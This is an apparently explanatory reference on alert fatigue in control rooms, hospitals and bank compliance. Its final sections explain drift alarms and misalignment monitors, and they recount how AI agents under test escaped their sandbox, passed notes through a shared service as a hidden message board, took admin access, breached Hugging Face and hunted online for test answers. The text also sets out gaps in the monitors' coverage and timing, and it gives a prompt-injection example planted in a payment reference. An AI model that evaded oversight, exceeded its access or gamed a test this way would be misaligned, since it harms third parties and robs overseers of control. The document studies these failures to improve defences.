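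Attributing alerts to a harmless cause is safer when staff also predict what should happen next and set a deadline for it. At Enbridge, if vapour had caused the alarms, the pressure should have recovered once oil filled the gap. A shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes. When that time passed without a recovery, the controllers should have treated a leak as the more likely explanation until someone ruled it out. The people who proposed the explanation also should not be able to override the deadline. The Enbridge supervisor could have enforced one but deferred to the analyst, which is partly why the NTSB recommended training control-room staff as teams.

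An operator on the third shift reviewed the previous shifts' readings himself and noticed the large drop in pressure during the original shutdown. A compliance team can get a similarly fresh look at an alert by showing a second reviewer the facts before the first reviewer's conclusion.

### Alarm floods and the limits that industry adopted

The Enbridge controllers had hours to reconsider, but operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had only seconds for each alarm. An electrical storm disrupted the refinery on 24 July 1994, and an explosion followed about five hours later. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

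*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the number of alarms as one of several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators more time to find the valve. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concluded that a plant should document the operator's response to each alarm and limit alarms to a number one operator can monitor.

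Two industry documents set numerical limits. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation issued in 2009.

| Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| One per 10 minutes on average (about 150 a day) | Very likely acceptable in both documents |
| One per 5 minutes on average (about 300 a day) | Manageable in EEMUA 191, and the most an operator can manage in ISA-18.2 |
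| More than one per minute on average | Very likely unacceptable in EEMUA 191 |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | A flood in ISA-18.2, acceptable less than 1% of the time |
| More than 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Excessive in EEMUA 191 |

The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 250 in 10 minutes. A nursing post covering two of the San Francisco beds would receive 374 audible alarms a day, more than the ISA maximum for normal operation.

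These limits are based more on engineers' experience than on experiments, and they don't apply directly to a bank, where most alerts can wait a few hours. ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm is more useful there: a signal of a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A compliance team could apply the same test and move any notice that requires no response from the review queue to a log.

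### Removing alerts and merging duplicates

Removing useless alerts is the most direct remedy. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Acceptance doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this doesn't prove that the pharmacists paid more attention. Suppose they had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the rate would double without any change in behaviour. Removing the alerts would save time, but a firm should judge the change by whether reviewers find more real cases.

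A firm that removes alerts because people usually dismiss them may remove some that people were wrong to ignore. In the San Francisco data, the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm is a good candidate for removal. It sounded 4,361 times, and 95% of those alarms were false. The condition needs no treatment even when real, and none of the alarms coincided with an emergency resuscitation. Alarms for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, were also mostly false (67%), but no hospital could do without them. The dismissal rate alone would not distinguish these two alarms, so someone also has to consider how serious the problem is when the alarm is real.

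A short delay before alerting can remove brief false alarms without removing the rule. In one cardiac unit, 91% of 6,196 alarms about a possible lack of blood to the heart lasted no more than a minute. Because the diagnostic criterion requires a change lasting at least a minute, a one-minute delay would have removed most of these alarms, but staff would have heard about real cases a minute later.

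Adjusting a threshold for one person can help even more. A patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute and the alarm limit was 130. Drew and colleagues note that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the repeated alarm for the irregular rhythm. However, a rise to 145 would then not have set off the heart rate alarm, so staff would have learned of it later.

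Banks and brokers need to be more careful about setting thresholds for individual customers, because a customer who sets off many alerts may be committing a crime. As the Regal Securities case suggests, someone without a stake in the account should establish that the activity is ordinary before raising the account's threshold, and set a date to check again.

The study found that clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders, which supports merging duplicates. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of later copies and accepted the rest, about one in eight. For drug alerts, they accepted only about one in 1,000 later copies. Suppressing copies after the first override would therefore have lost almost no accepted drug alerts. It would have lost more accepted reminders, perhaps because some patients who refused a vaccine in October agreed to it in December.

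A compliance team must first decide what counts as a duplicate. Software can safely merge two alerts about the same trade, but alerts about different trades by the same customer may show a pattern. US Bank's 90-day limit on repeat alerts hid such patterns. Instead of merging these alerts, the software can group them into one case that shows a running count and total value and reopens when a new event occurs. If a customer triggers twelve alerts, the reviewer opens one case and still sees all twelve events.

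### Ranking alerts and showing the evidence

Ranking alerts by severity helps people find the urgent ones first. According to the review of nursing vigilance, hospitals have shown that tiered alerts are feasible, but only in single-site studies. ISA-18.2 suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a high-priority label means little if most alarms carry it. To keep the top category small, someone has to refuse requests from departments that each consider their own alerts urgent. Alerts in the lowest category may go unopened, as with review by risk score.

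People can still dismiss a severe alert if someone explains it incorrectly. Enbridge classed its five-minute leak alarm as severe, which required the operator to notify the shift lead. The operator did so, and the shift lead consulted the analyst, who gave the wrong answer. Severe alerts should therefore require an action, such as stopping the line, rather than only notifying more people.

Showing the evidence behind an alert lets the recipient check it quickly. The San Francisco monitors recorded seven heart traces but displayed only two at the bedside. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a single trace showed a normal rhythm while movement or other interference distorted the rest. That trace was often not on the screen, so a nurse could easily have mistaken the alarm for a real emergency. The Drew team's checkers could classify 94% of the alarms using only the seven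 heart traces, without blood pressure or other signals.

This supports displaying the facts that would settle the question, such as the owners of both accounts in a suspected wash trade. It does not show that longer explanations help. They take time to read, and a reviewer can miss the one fact that matters in a long list.

Some hospitals require clinicians to enter a reason before overriding a severe alert. The evidence for this practice also comes from single-site studies. The requirement adds work to every justified override, and people can satisfy it with a stock phrase, as analysts at some brokers did when closing alerts. It is therefore best to reserve the requirement for a few severe alerts and to check some of the reasons entered.

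### Warnings and blocks

On 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs* notes that it was a bank holiday in the UK. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK financial markets regulator, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader tried to cancel, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount.

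The Citigroup trader who placed the mistaken sell order had seen a warning. The FCA found that the trader could override a pop-up without scrolling down to read all the alerts in it, as quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. Citigroup had no hard block (a control that the user cannot override) that would have rejected the whole basket of equities. Its real-time monitoring was also too slow to escalate internal alerts about the order. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million after a settlement discount (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024), and the PRA, the UK's bank supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

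The pop-up relied on the judgement of the trader who had just made the mistake and presumably believed the order was right. Forcing the trader to scroll might have helped, but people can scroll without reading. A single line at the top comparing the basket's total value with the desk's usual orders would have been harder to miss. A hard block would have been safer still, and at that size it would have had almost no downside, because no trader has a legitimate need to sell $444 billion of shares in a day.

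Blocks do more harm where legitimate exceptions are common. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomized trial of a near-total block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of comparable cases under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

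A firm can handle rare exceptions by letting a second person release a blocked order. For example, a broker might reject any basket above $10 billion and hold smaller baskets above $500 million until a supervisor releases them. The supervisor should see the total value and confirm the intended amount with the trader, not just approve the trader's override. This delays genuine large orders and requires a supervisor to be available on bank holidays.

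Even when an alert arrives after the transaction, the software can prevent an analyst from closing a high-risk case until a second reviewer agrees. That reviewer can develop alert fatigue too. If second reviewers have approved each of the last 200 requests within seconds, the firm should examine a sample to see whether the requests were all sound or whether the reviewers are approving them without reading them.

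## Using software to sort and close alerts

Vendors sell tools that sort alerts or close them automatically. Much of the research on these tools comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's computers and networks for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and divides the work into four jobs: filtering alerts, ranking them, linking related ones, and using a language model to gather context or draft a decision.

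### Four jobs for software

Filtering closes probably harmless alerts before an analyst sees them. Developers usually train a filter on analysts' past decisions so that it can estimate how likely a new alert is to be harmless from a combination of facts, such as its type and the time since the last similar alert. The filter closes alerts whose estimated likelihood is above a cut-off. Since a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary review, developers try to remove as many alerts as possible while limiting the share of true alerts lost. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the usual limit in working systems is 2%.

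Suppose the example bank, with its 20,780 alerts a month, installs a filter that closes 60% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones. The filter closes 12,004 alerts, of which 16 are true. Twenty-five analysts can review the rest and find 784 true cases, while 40 analysts working by risk score found 716. This result depends on the filter closing only 2% of true alerts, a rate that an overall accuracy figure can hide. A filter that closed every alert would be 96% accurate but would find no true cases. In one large security centre, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, so closing every alert there would be about 99.99% accurate.

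Ranking orders alerts so that analysts start with the most important. A typical score combines the severity of the alert with the importance of the computer or account, its recent behaviour and any known threats. Some systems instead add up points for each customer or computer and raise an alert only when the total passes a threshold. This can reveal a slow pattern that no single event would show, but it also hides every event until the threshold is passed, so it is partly a filter.

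Software can link alerts that belong to the same incident. An attack might begin with a deceptive email, continue with a stolen password and end with copied files, and each step may trigger an alert in a different system. The software draws a network of alerts, users and computers, connects those that share a cause, a user or a time, and looks for clusters. These networks quickly become too large to search, and trimming them can remove the rare path that an attacker took. A wrong link can also lead an analyst to assume that one alert's harmless explanation applies to the whole group.

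A language model can retrieve an account's history, summarize it and draft a disposition. In a ten-month study at one security centre, 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries, most often to understand computer commands or to write and edit text. They used it mainly to make sense of evidence rather than for high-stakes decisions. Microsoft tested its own security assistant on 149 novice analysts and found that they worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. But the trial was not blinded, and nobody has independently repeated it.

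The time saved depends on how long analysts spend checking the draft. Ndichu and colleagues propose a ratio to measure this:

speed gain = manual time / (model's time + checking + switching between tools + remaining work)

If a manual review takes 20 minutes and the four parts of a software-assisted review take 1, 8, 1 and 6 minutes, the analyst works 1.25 times as fast with the software. Without the 8-minute check, the analyst would work 2.5 times as fast, so an analyst with a backlog has a strong reason to skip it. Checking is especially important because the model's input may include text written by a suspect. For example, a payment reference could contain an instruction to treat the payment as approved.

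### Ordering the queue or closing alerts unseen

Ranking, linking and drafting normally leave the decision to a person. A filter closes alerts nobody has seen, as does a language model that can submit its own draft as the final disposition. Vendors may call all of these triage, so a firm should ask what happens to an alert that nobody opens.

Ranked alerts stay in the queue and count towards the backlog, while automatically closed alerts count as finished work. Alerts at the bottom of a ranked queue also go unreviewed if analysts never reach them, but managers can see how many there are. At Community Federal Savings Bank, software closed most alerts, so managers would have learned little from the size of the backlog.

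### What 87 studies tested

The survey covers research from 2015 to 2026. It found 1,842 records, kept 119 and based its main analysis on 87 studies that reported measured results.

| Job | Studies | Real alert data or live use | Public test data or simulated attacks | Limited or artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Ranking | 26 | 2 | 19 | 5 |
| Linking | 30 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
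| Language models | 20 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 87 | 9 | 65 | 13 |

Nine studies is a small number, and only two of them are peer-reviewed tests of a remedy by teams that share no authors with the survey. Of the other seven, one measured a centre's alerts without testing a remedy, and two, the GPT-4 study and Microsoft's trial, had not been peer reviewed. The remaining four share authors with the survey. The survey discloses this, and its other co-authors graded those studies.

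In one of these two tests, a system called DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by a reported 90%. The system groups similar sequences of events, and an analyst labels each group instead of each alert. It underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases, but an attacker could in theory confuse it by adding extra events. Some of the researchers who wrote the survey built a filter that cut false positives by 53% in a company's records, but they did not follow its performance over time.

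Test data often differ from the alerts in an analyst's queue. About two-thirds of the filtering studies used two public collections of network traffic, which contain no alerts. Many collections label activity as an attack or harmless but don't show what an analyst decided. Most ranking studies measured how well the software classified alerts, although in practice it matters more how many true cases analysts would find in the time they have.

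Only one of the 87 studies tested its software in more than one environment. According to Ndichu and colleagues, models trained at one security centre consistently fail at others, partly because they learn local facts, such as that a particular computer is always harmless. The survey also found very few negative results and advises readers to treat the published figures as upper limits. A bank should therefore train a filter on its own alerts, using older ones for training and newer ones for testing. If the dates are mixed, the filter can learn from alerts that came after the ones it is tested on.

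### A public-health team that gave up its alerts

The Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors up to five million data points a day on cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group abandoned conventional alerts.

Delphi's software compared each new figure with recent ones and raised an alert when the difference was unusually large. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and reviewers found little reason to continue after examining some of them. Combining alerts into batches hid important events because nobody knew in advance which groupings would be useful. When a day's alerts were dull, reviewers could not tell whether nothing had happened or the thresholds were badly set.

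The reviewers went back to inspecting charts manually and did so for 120 weeks. They followed their intuition, for example about something they had heard on the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in data that the screen did not show first.

The team then replaced the thresholds with a ranking. A statistical method scores each data point by how far it differs from what the users expect, and reviewers start with the highest scores. For 30 weeks, the team ran this method with only a plain page of charts. It then built a full review screen, where a reviewer can compare a county with its state and other counties, and record the type and severity of an event. During a three-month evaluation, the team added filters, panels showing where high scores clustered, and a display of how scores changed as the data were revised.

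With the full system, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as by manual inspection and five times as fast as with the ranking alone (six times, according to the paper's conclusion). They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two by hand. They corrected none of these records, but had made at least three corrections over a similar period with the ranking alone. They also identified a larger number of broad patterns, such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness across several parts of Puerto Rico. They had recorded two with the ranking alone and none by manual inspection.

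The 54-fold gain is relative to reviewers who had already stopped using the alerts and were searching through charts instead, although the paper's abstract presents it as an improvement on alert-based methods. Judging by the figures, the ranking alone made reviewers about 9 to 11 times as fast, and the review screen provided the rest of the gain. A firm that buys a ranking model but leaves its analysts to gather context from several other systems may therefore get only part of the benefit.

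The evaluation involved only three reviewers, two of whom had helped develop the system. It counted the events they recorded but not the ones they missed. Delphi's reviewers could also stop whenever the list no longer seemed worth their time, while a bank would have to justify leaving the rest unopened.

Delphi never let the software decide alone. The health officials and others who used its data wanted a person to verify every result, partly because of liability and partly because a new rule for counting hospital patients can look like an outbreak to software. A person who knows about the rule can recognize the cause.

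### When software repeats a mistake

The main objection to automatic closing is that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a criminal ring triggers 12 alerts and a different analyst reviews each one. Even if each analyst has a 70% chance of missing the crime, the chance that all 12 miss it is only about 1.4%. A filter that wrongly closes only 2% of true alerts may still close all 12 if the ring's payments fall within that 2%, and it may close the next 12 as well.

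This calculation assumes that analysts make their mistakes independently, which is often untrue. SpeedRoute's reviewers closed spoofing alerts whenever the security had been in the news, and two shifts of Enbridge's controllers accepted the same wrong explanation. Still, a new person may look at the facts differently, as the operator on Enbridge's third shift did, while a fixed rule repeats the same mistake until someone changes it.

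Automatic closing also removes the evidence of the mistake. If nobody reviews a closed alert, the firm doesn't learn that it was true, and the filter's record looks perfect. Retraining the filter on its own closures then trains it to close similar alerts. Analysts' decisions can be poor training data too, because the filter learns the errors that tired analysts make. A filter trained on Velocity Clearing's records, in which staff closed 98% of alerts without investigating, would probably learn to close nearly everything, and it would seem accurate when tested against those records.

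Criminals can also learn what a filter closes, and Ndichu and colleagues found that developers of working filters seldom report any defence against this.

### Checks on automatic closing

The most direct reply to this objection is to have people review a random sample of the closed alerts without seeing the software's reasons. Some systems send people only the alerts that the software classifies with low confidence. This uses their time well, but it can't catch high-confidence mistakes. In the bank example, only one in 750 closed alerts is true. A small sample would probably contain no true alerts, so the bank should work out the sample size in advance.

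Reviewing 1,000 closed alerts a month would take fewer than three analysts, and the filter in the example frees 33 by reducing the number needed from 58 to 25. A bank that doesn't review closed alerts has no good basis for saying that its filter misses only 2% of true alerts.

Before closing an alert, a firm can also require a separate model to agree. If two models each miss 2% of true alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 0.04%. If they were trained on the same analysts' decisions, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 2%. The second model therefore needs different training data or a different method, and it must receive the alerts that the first would close. In a system that works in stages, such as OpenAI's monitor for AI agents, a later stage can't correct a case that an earlier one never passes on.

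The last safeguard is to limit what software may close. It could close only the alerts that would qualify for bulk closing, and leave people to review severe alerts, repeated alerts about one customer and unfamiliar kinds of activity. Each closing rule can have an expiry date, so someone has to justify renewing it. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that the system itself enforce such limits and keep a log that nobody can alter, showing which facts led to each decision. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

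### What US bank regulators expect

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued in April, covers statistical models. It replaced general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

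The guidance would cover a filter or ranking model that relies on statistics. It excludes generative AI, AI agents, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as "close every alert below $500".

**Validation.** A bank should normally validate a model before using it. People with enough expertise, independence and influence to force changes should examine its design and assumptions. The bank should then compare the model's results with what happened, and keep monitoring the model as customers and products change. For a filter, this comparison depends on the random checks of closed alerts. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

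For documentation, the Federal Reserve describes a model inventory with enough information to understand each model's risks, and records that track recommendations, responses and exceptions. It lets the bank decide how detailed these should be.

The guidance is less specific about change control. It says that the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes, and that using a model for a new purpose may call for more analysis. By that standard, a bank that starts using its ranking model to close the lowest-scoring alerts has put the model to a new use, even if the code hasn't changed.

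On 4 November, the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners on language models and AI agents, *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the US government's current term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, but it shows what examiners may ask. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's view that a simple agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. By the same reasoning, a basic tool that closes alerts may need tighter control than an advanced one that drafts decisions for an analyst. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses that may receive closer attention.

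The framework goes further than the April guidance on changes to systems. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validating a system once may not be enough if new prompts, model updates or a vendor's changes can alter its behaviour. Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a high-consequence system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider keeping records that let them reconstruct significant AI actions, and having procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions.

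Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examiners. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* notes that even a bank that says it uses no AI may have to produce its software inventory and records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

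To meet these expectations, a bank could record the versions of the model, prompt and threshold used for each automatic closure, so that it can reopen the affected alerts if a version proves faulty. When the bank compares the old and new versions before a change, people should review the alerts that only the new version would close.

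## Escalating alerts about AI agents and stopping them

A bank that lets a model close alerts needs to know when the model gets worse. Drift alarms detect this by tracking changes in the model's data or accuracy since launch. A company that lets AI agents work unattended needs to know when they do something nobody authorized, which misalignment monitors detect. With either kind of alarm, someone has to decide whether the problem is serious enough to stop the software. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, staff read several warnings and let the work continue.

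### Why drift alarms go unanswered

A model learns from past data, so it can get worse when the data change. Suppose a bank trains a filter on card and cheque payments and then launches instant transfers. The filter now receives inputs unlike those it learned from, which is called covariate drift. If criminals also start making small payments that used to be typical of honest customers, those payments become more likely to be criminal than they were in the training data, which is an example of concept drift.

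*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's performance can decline in this way without any obvious failure, while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use stay normal. Firms therefore need a separate alarm. One kind compares recent inputs with those from launch. Another compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, which is more useful but slower, since a bank may wait months to learn whether a payment was criminal.

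Many of the 44 studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic working conditions, so the reasons people ignore drift alarms are partly inference. One likely reason is the number of false alarms. A team that tests 200 input fields every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each test, should expect two false alarms a day. If the fields are independent, 87% of days will have at least one. Large samples also set off alarms for differences too small to matter. With a million payments in each sample, a rise in the share of customers over 65 from 10.0% to 10.2% would set off the alarm, although it would probably make little difference to the filter.

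A correct drift alarm may show only that the data have changed, not that the model's decisions have become worse. The recipient may also have no power to respond. Operations staff can keep a model running without having permission to retrain it, and the people who built it may have moved to other work. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools rarely connect such signals to an accountable person. The model keeps producing answers, so ignoring the alarm has no immediate consequence.

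A better alarm measures harm and comes with an agreed response. In the earlier bank filter example, one in 750 automatically closed alerts was a true case, so a monthly sample of 1,000 closed alerts should contain one or two. Six or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 400. To avoid arguing about whether to stop the filter while it is wrongly closing true cases, the bank could decide in advance that finding six or more stops it from closing alerts, and that analysts review those alerts instead until a named person finds the cause.

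### What misalignment monitors read

An AI agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and usually writes out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") as it goes. A misalignment monitor sends this reasoning and a log of the agent's actions to another AI model, which looks for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. The reasoning helps the model tell whether an action is innocent. For example, an agent that opens a password file may be fixing a login fault at a user's request, or it may be looking for a way into a system it has no permission to use.

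OpenAI has monitored its employees' coding agents in this way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the company's figures from March 2026, which cover five months and tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

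That is fewer than seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team could review properly. But the figures cover only coding. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, OpenAI writes that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding use "rather than research workloads", which include training and testing new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days earlier, differs slightly in that it lists training runs for the most advanced models among the priorities, but adds that monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. On either account, the good record from March is little evidence of how well monitoring worked where the July incident began.

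### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were looking for the answers online. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

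Around May 26, agents in training runs reached the internet through a route that OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed instances of disallowed internet access at about that time. It also saw an agent using a shared software service as an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. OpenAI's account mentions no decision to stop the runs or escalate the matter, and the agents kept using the service in June.

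On June 27, a cybersecurity tool flagged a port sweep inside the research environment. A port sweep probes a network for services that accept connections and is a common early step in an intrusion. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until July 5.

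Heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared service late on July 4, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorized administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without the known flaw, and told the vendor about it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Early on July 8 (UTC), agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

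The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and continued the intrusion until July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week afterwards, and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

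On July 19, the cybersecurity tool raised another alert, about unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and stopped the evaluations. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and without that attack OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

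OpenAI is the main source for the events of May and June. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent only six days in total working at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7–13. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited its scope to that week. An outside account of who decided what on June 27 would be more useful here than more detail about the attack.

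### How each response failed

The table applies the five failures from the start of this reference to each step.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Decision | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent had used a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | No recorded stop | Examined and nothing done |
| June 27 | An evaluation had caused a port sweep | Let the evaluation continue | Examined and nothing done |
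| July 5 | Someone or something had taken control of a shared service | Repair the service and resume on July 7 | Examined, but only partly acted on |
| July 11–13 | Nothing about the breach | None | Never raised |
| July 19 | Agents were misusing accounts on OpenAI's systems | Stop the evaluations | None, but six days after the breach ended |

The table includes the May observation, which came from people rather than a monitoring alert, because it gave OpenAI the same chance to act. More reviewers might not have helped on June 27 or July 5, since people had already opened and investigated the alerts. The weaknesses were in how reviewers judged severity, how teams shared what they knew, and who could order a stop.

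The June responders correctly traced the port sweep to an evaluation, whereas the controllers at Enbridge were wrong about what caused their leak alarms. But the sweep was still unacceptable, because the agents were probing the network around the test. Responders expect to see hacking during a test of hacking ability, so they need to check whether the target is part of the test. An evaluation plan that listed the permitted targets would have let the on-call staff check this quickly.

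Information at OpenAI was also split between teams. One team had seen disallowed internet access in May. The June responders knew about the message board and the route into the network, and the July responders found the administrator account. Each finding had its own narrow explanation, such as odd behaviour in training, a noisy test or a flaw in a vendor's software. Together, the findings showed agents sharing information and repeatedly getting past their restrictions for almost six weeks. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

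A shared case file could have connected these events, much as grouping alerts by customer lets an analyst see a pattern of trades. OpenAI says part of the difficulty is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual definitions of a safety or security incident. If each team has to decide whether an alert belongs to it, an unfamiliar case can end up with no owner. An organization can avoid this by assigning every alert about an agent to one owner, who then brings in other teams.

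It is less clear who had the authority to stop the evaluation. The on-call staff "advised" against stopping it, but they may have made the decision themselves or somebody else may have accepted their advice. OpenAI has since promised to define who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) criticized the company's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. The criticism is fair about June 27, because the report gives the advice but not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is reviewing its processes separately.

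Before the restart on July 7, responders had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the agents still had a reason to look for another one. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A person approving a restart should therefore ask why the agents broke out as well as how. Removing the unsolved tasks, or ending each attempt sooner, might have reduced the pressure to cheat.

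Stopping the June evaluation would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before July 11, though it would not have prevented the breach by itself, since the company could have run the same model again the next day. It might also have shown how hard it was to stop the model completely. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on July 19 and 20, but did not report until July 23 that all work with the model's family had ended. It stopped the remaining training and use of the main model on July 25, and found and shut down another version on July 29. A person with authority to stop an agent also needs a list of where it is running and a control that stops every copy.

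### Pausing unless the alarm is clearly false

Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule.

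In June, the evaluation continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is enough reason to stop, and a responder who wants the work to continue must produce evidence.

The alert that the cybersecurity tool raised at 12:03 UTC on July 19 illustrates what the rule could achieve. The rule allows up to an hour for notice and a decision, so staff would have had to pause the evaluation by 13:03. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents stole more credentials at 14:43 and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. A pause that worked would have prevented both, but not the Hugging Face breach, which had ended six days earlier.

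The result for June 27 depends on how the procedure defines "false positive". The responders knew which evaluation had caused the port sweep, so they might have called the alert false and let the agents continue. The procedure needs a narrower definition so that responders do not let agents continue just because they recognize the cause of an alert. An alert could count as false only if the activity did not happen or the written test plan allowed it.

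The first 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts. According to an October 29 company post described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitor checks the record of coding agents and the most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With that interval, an agent could act for 30 minutes before a check, another 30 before staff are notified and another 30 before they have to decide.

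AI agents can do a lot in ninety minutes. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed disclosure of data from the company's servers. For the clearest violations, such as contact with a forbidden network, an automatic pause is therefore safer than paging staff. According to NDTV Profit, some critical alerts can already pause the affected work while staff investigate.

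OpenAI has not yet applied the full procedure to everything its agents do. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that only alerts about the most advanced training runs can page staff at any hour. Alerts about other work page staff during business hours, and paging is off for internal coding agents. OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would automatically pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

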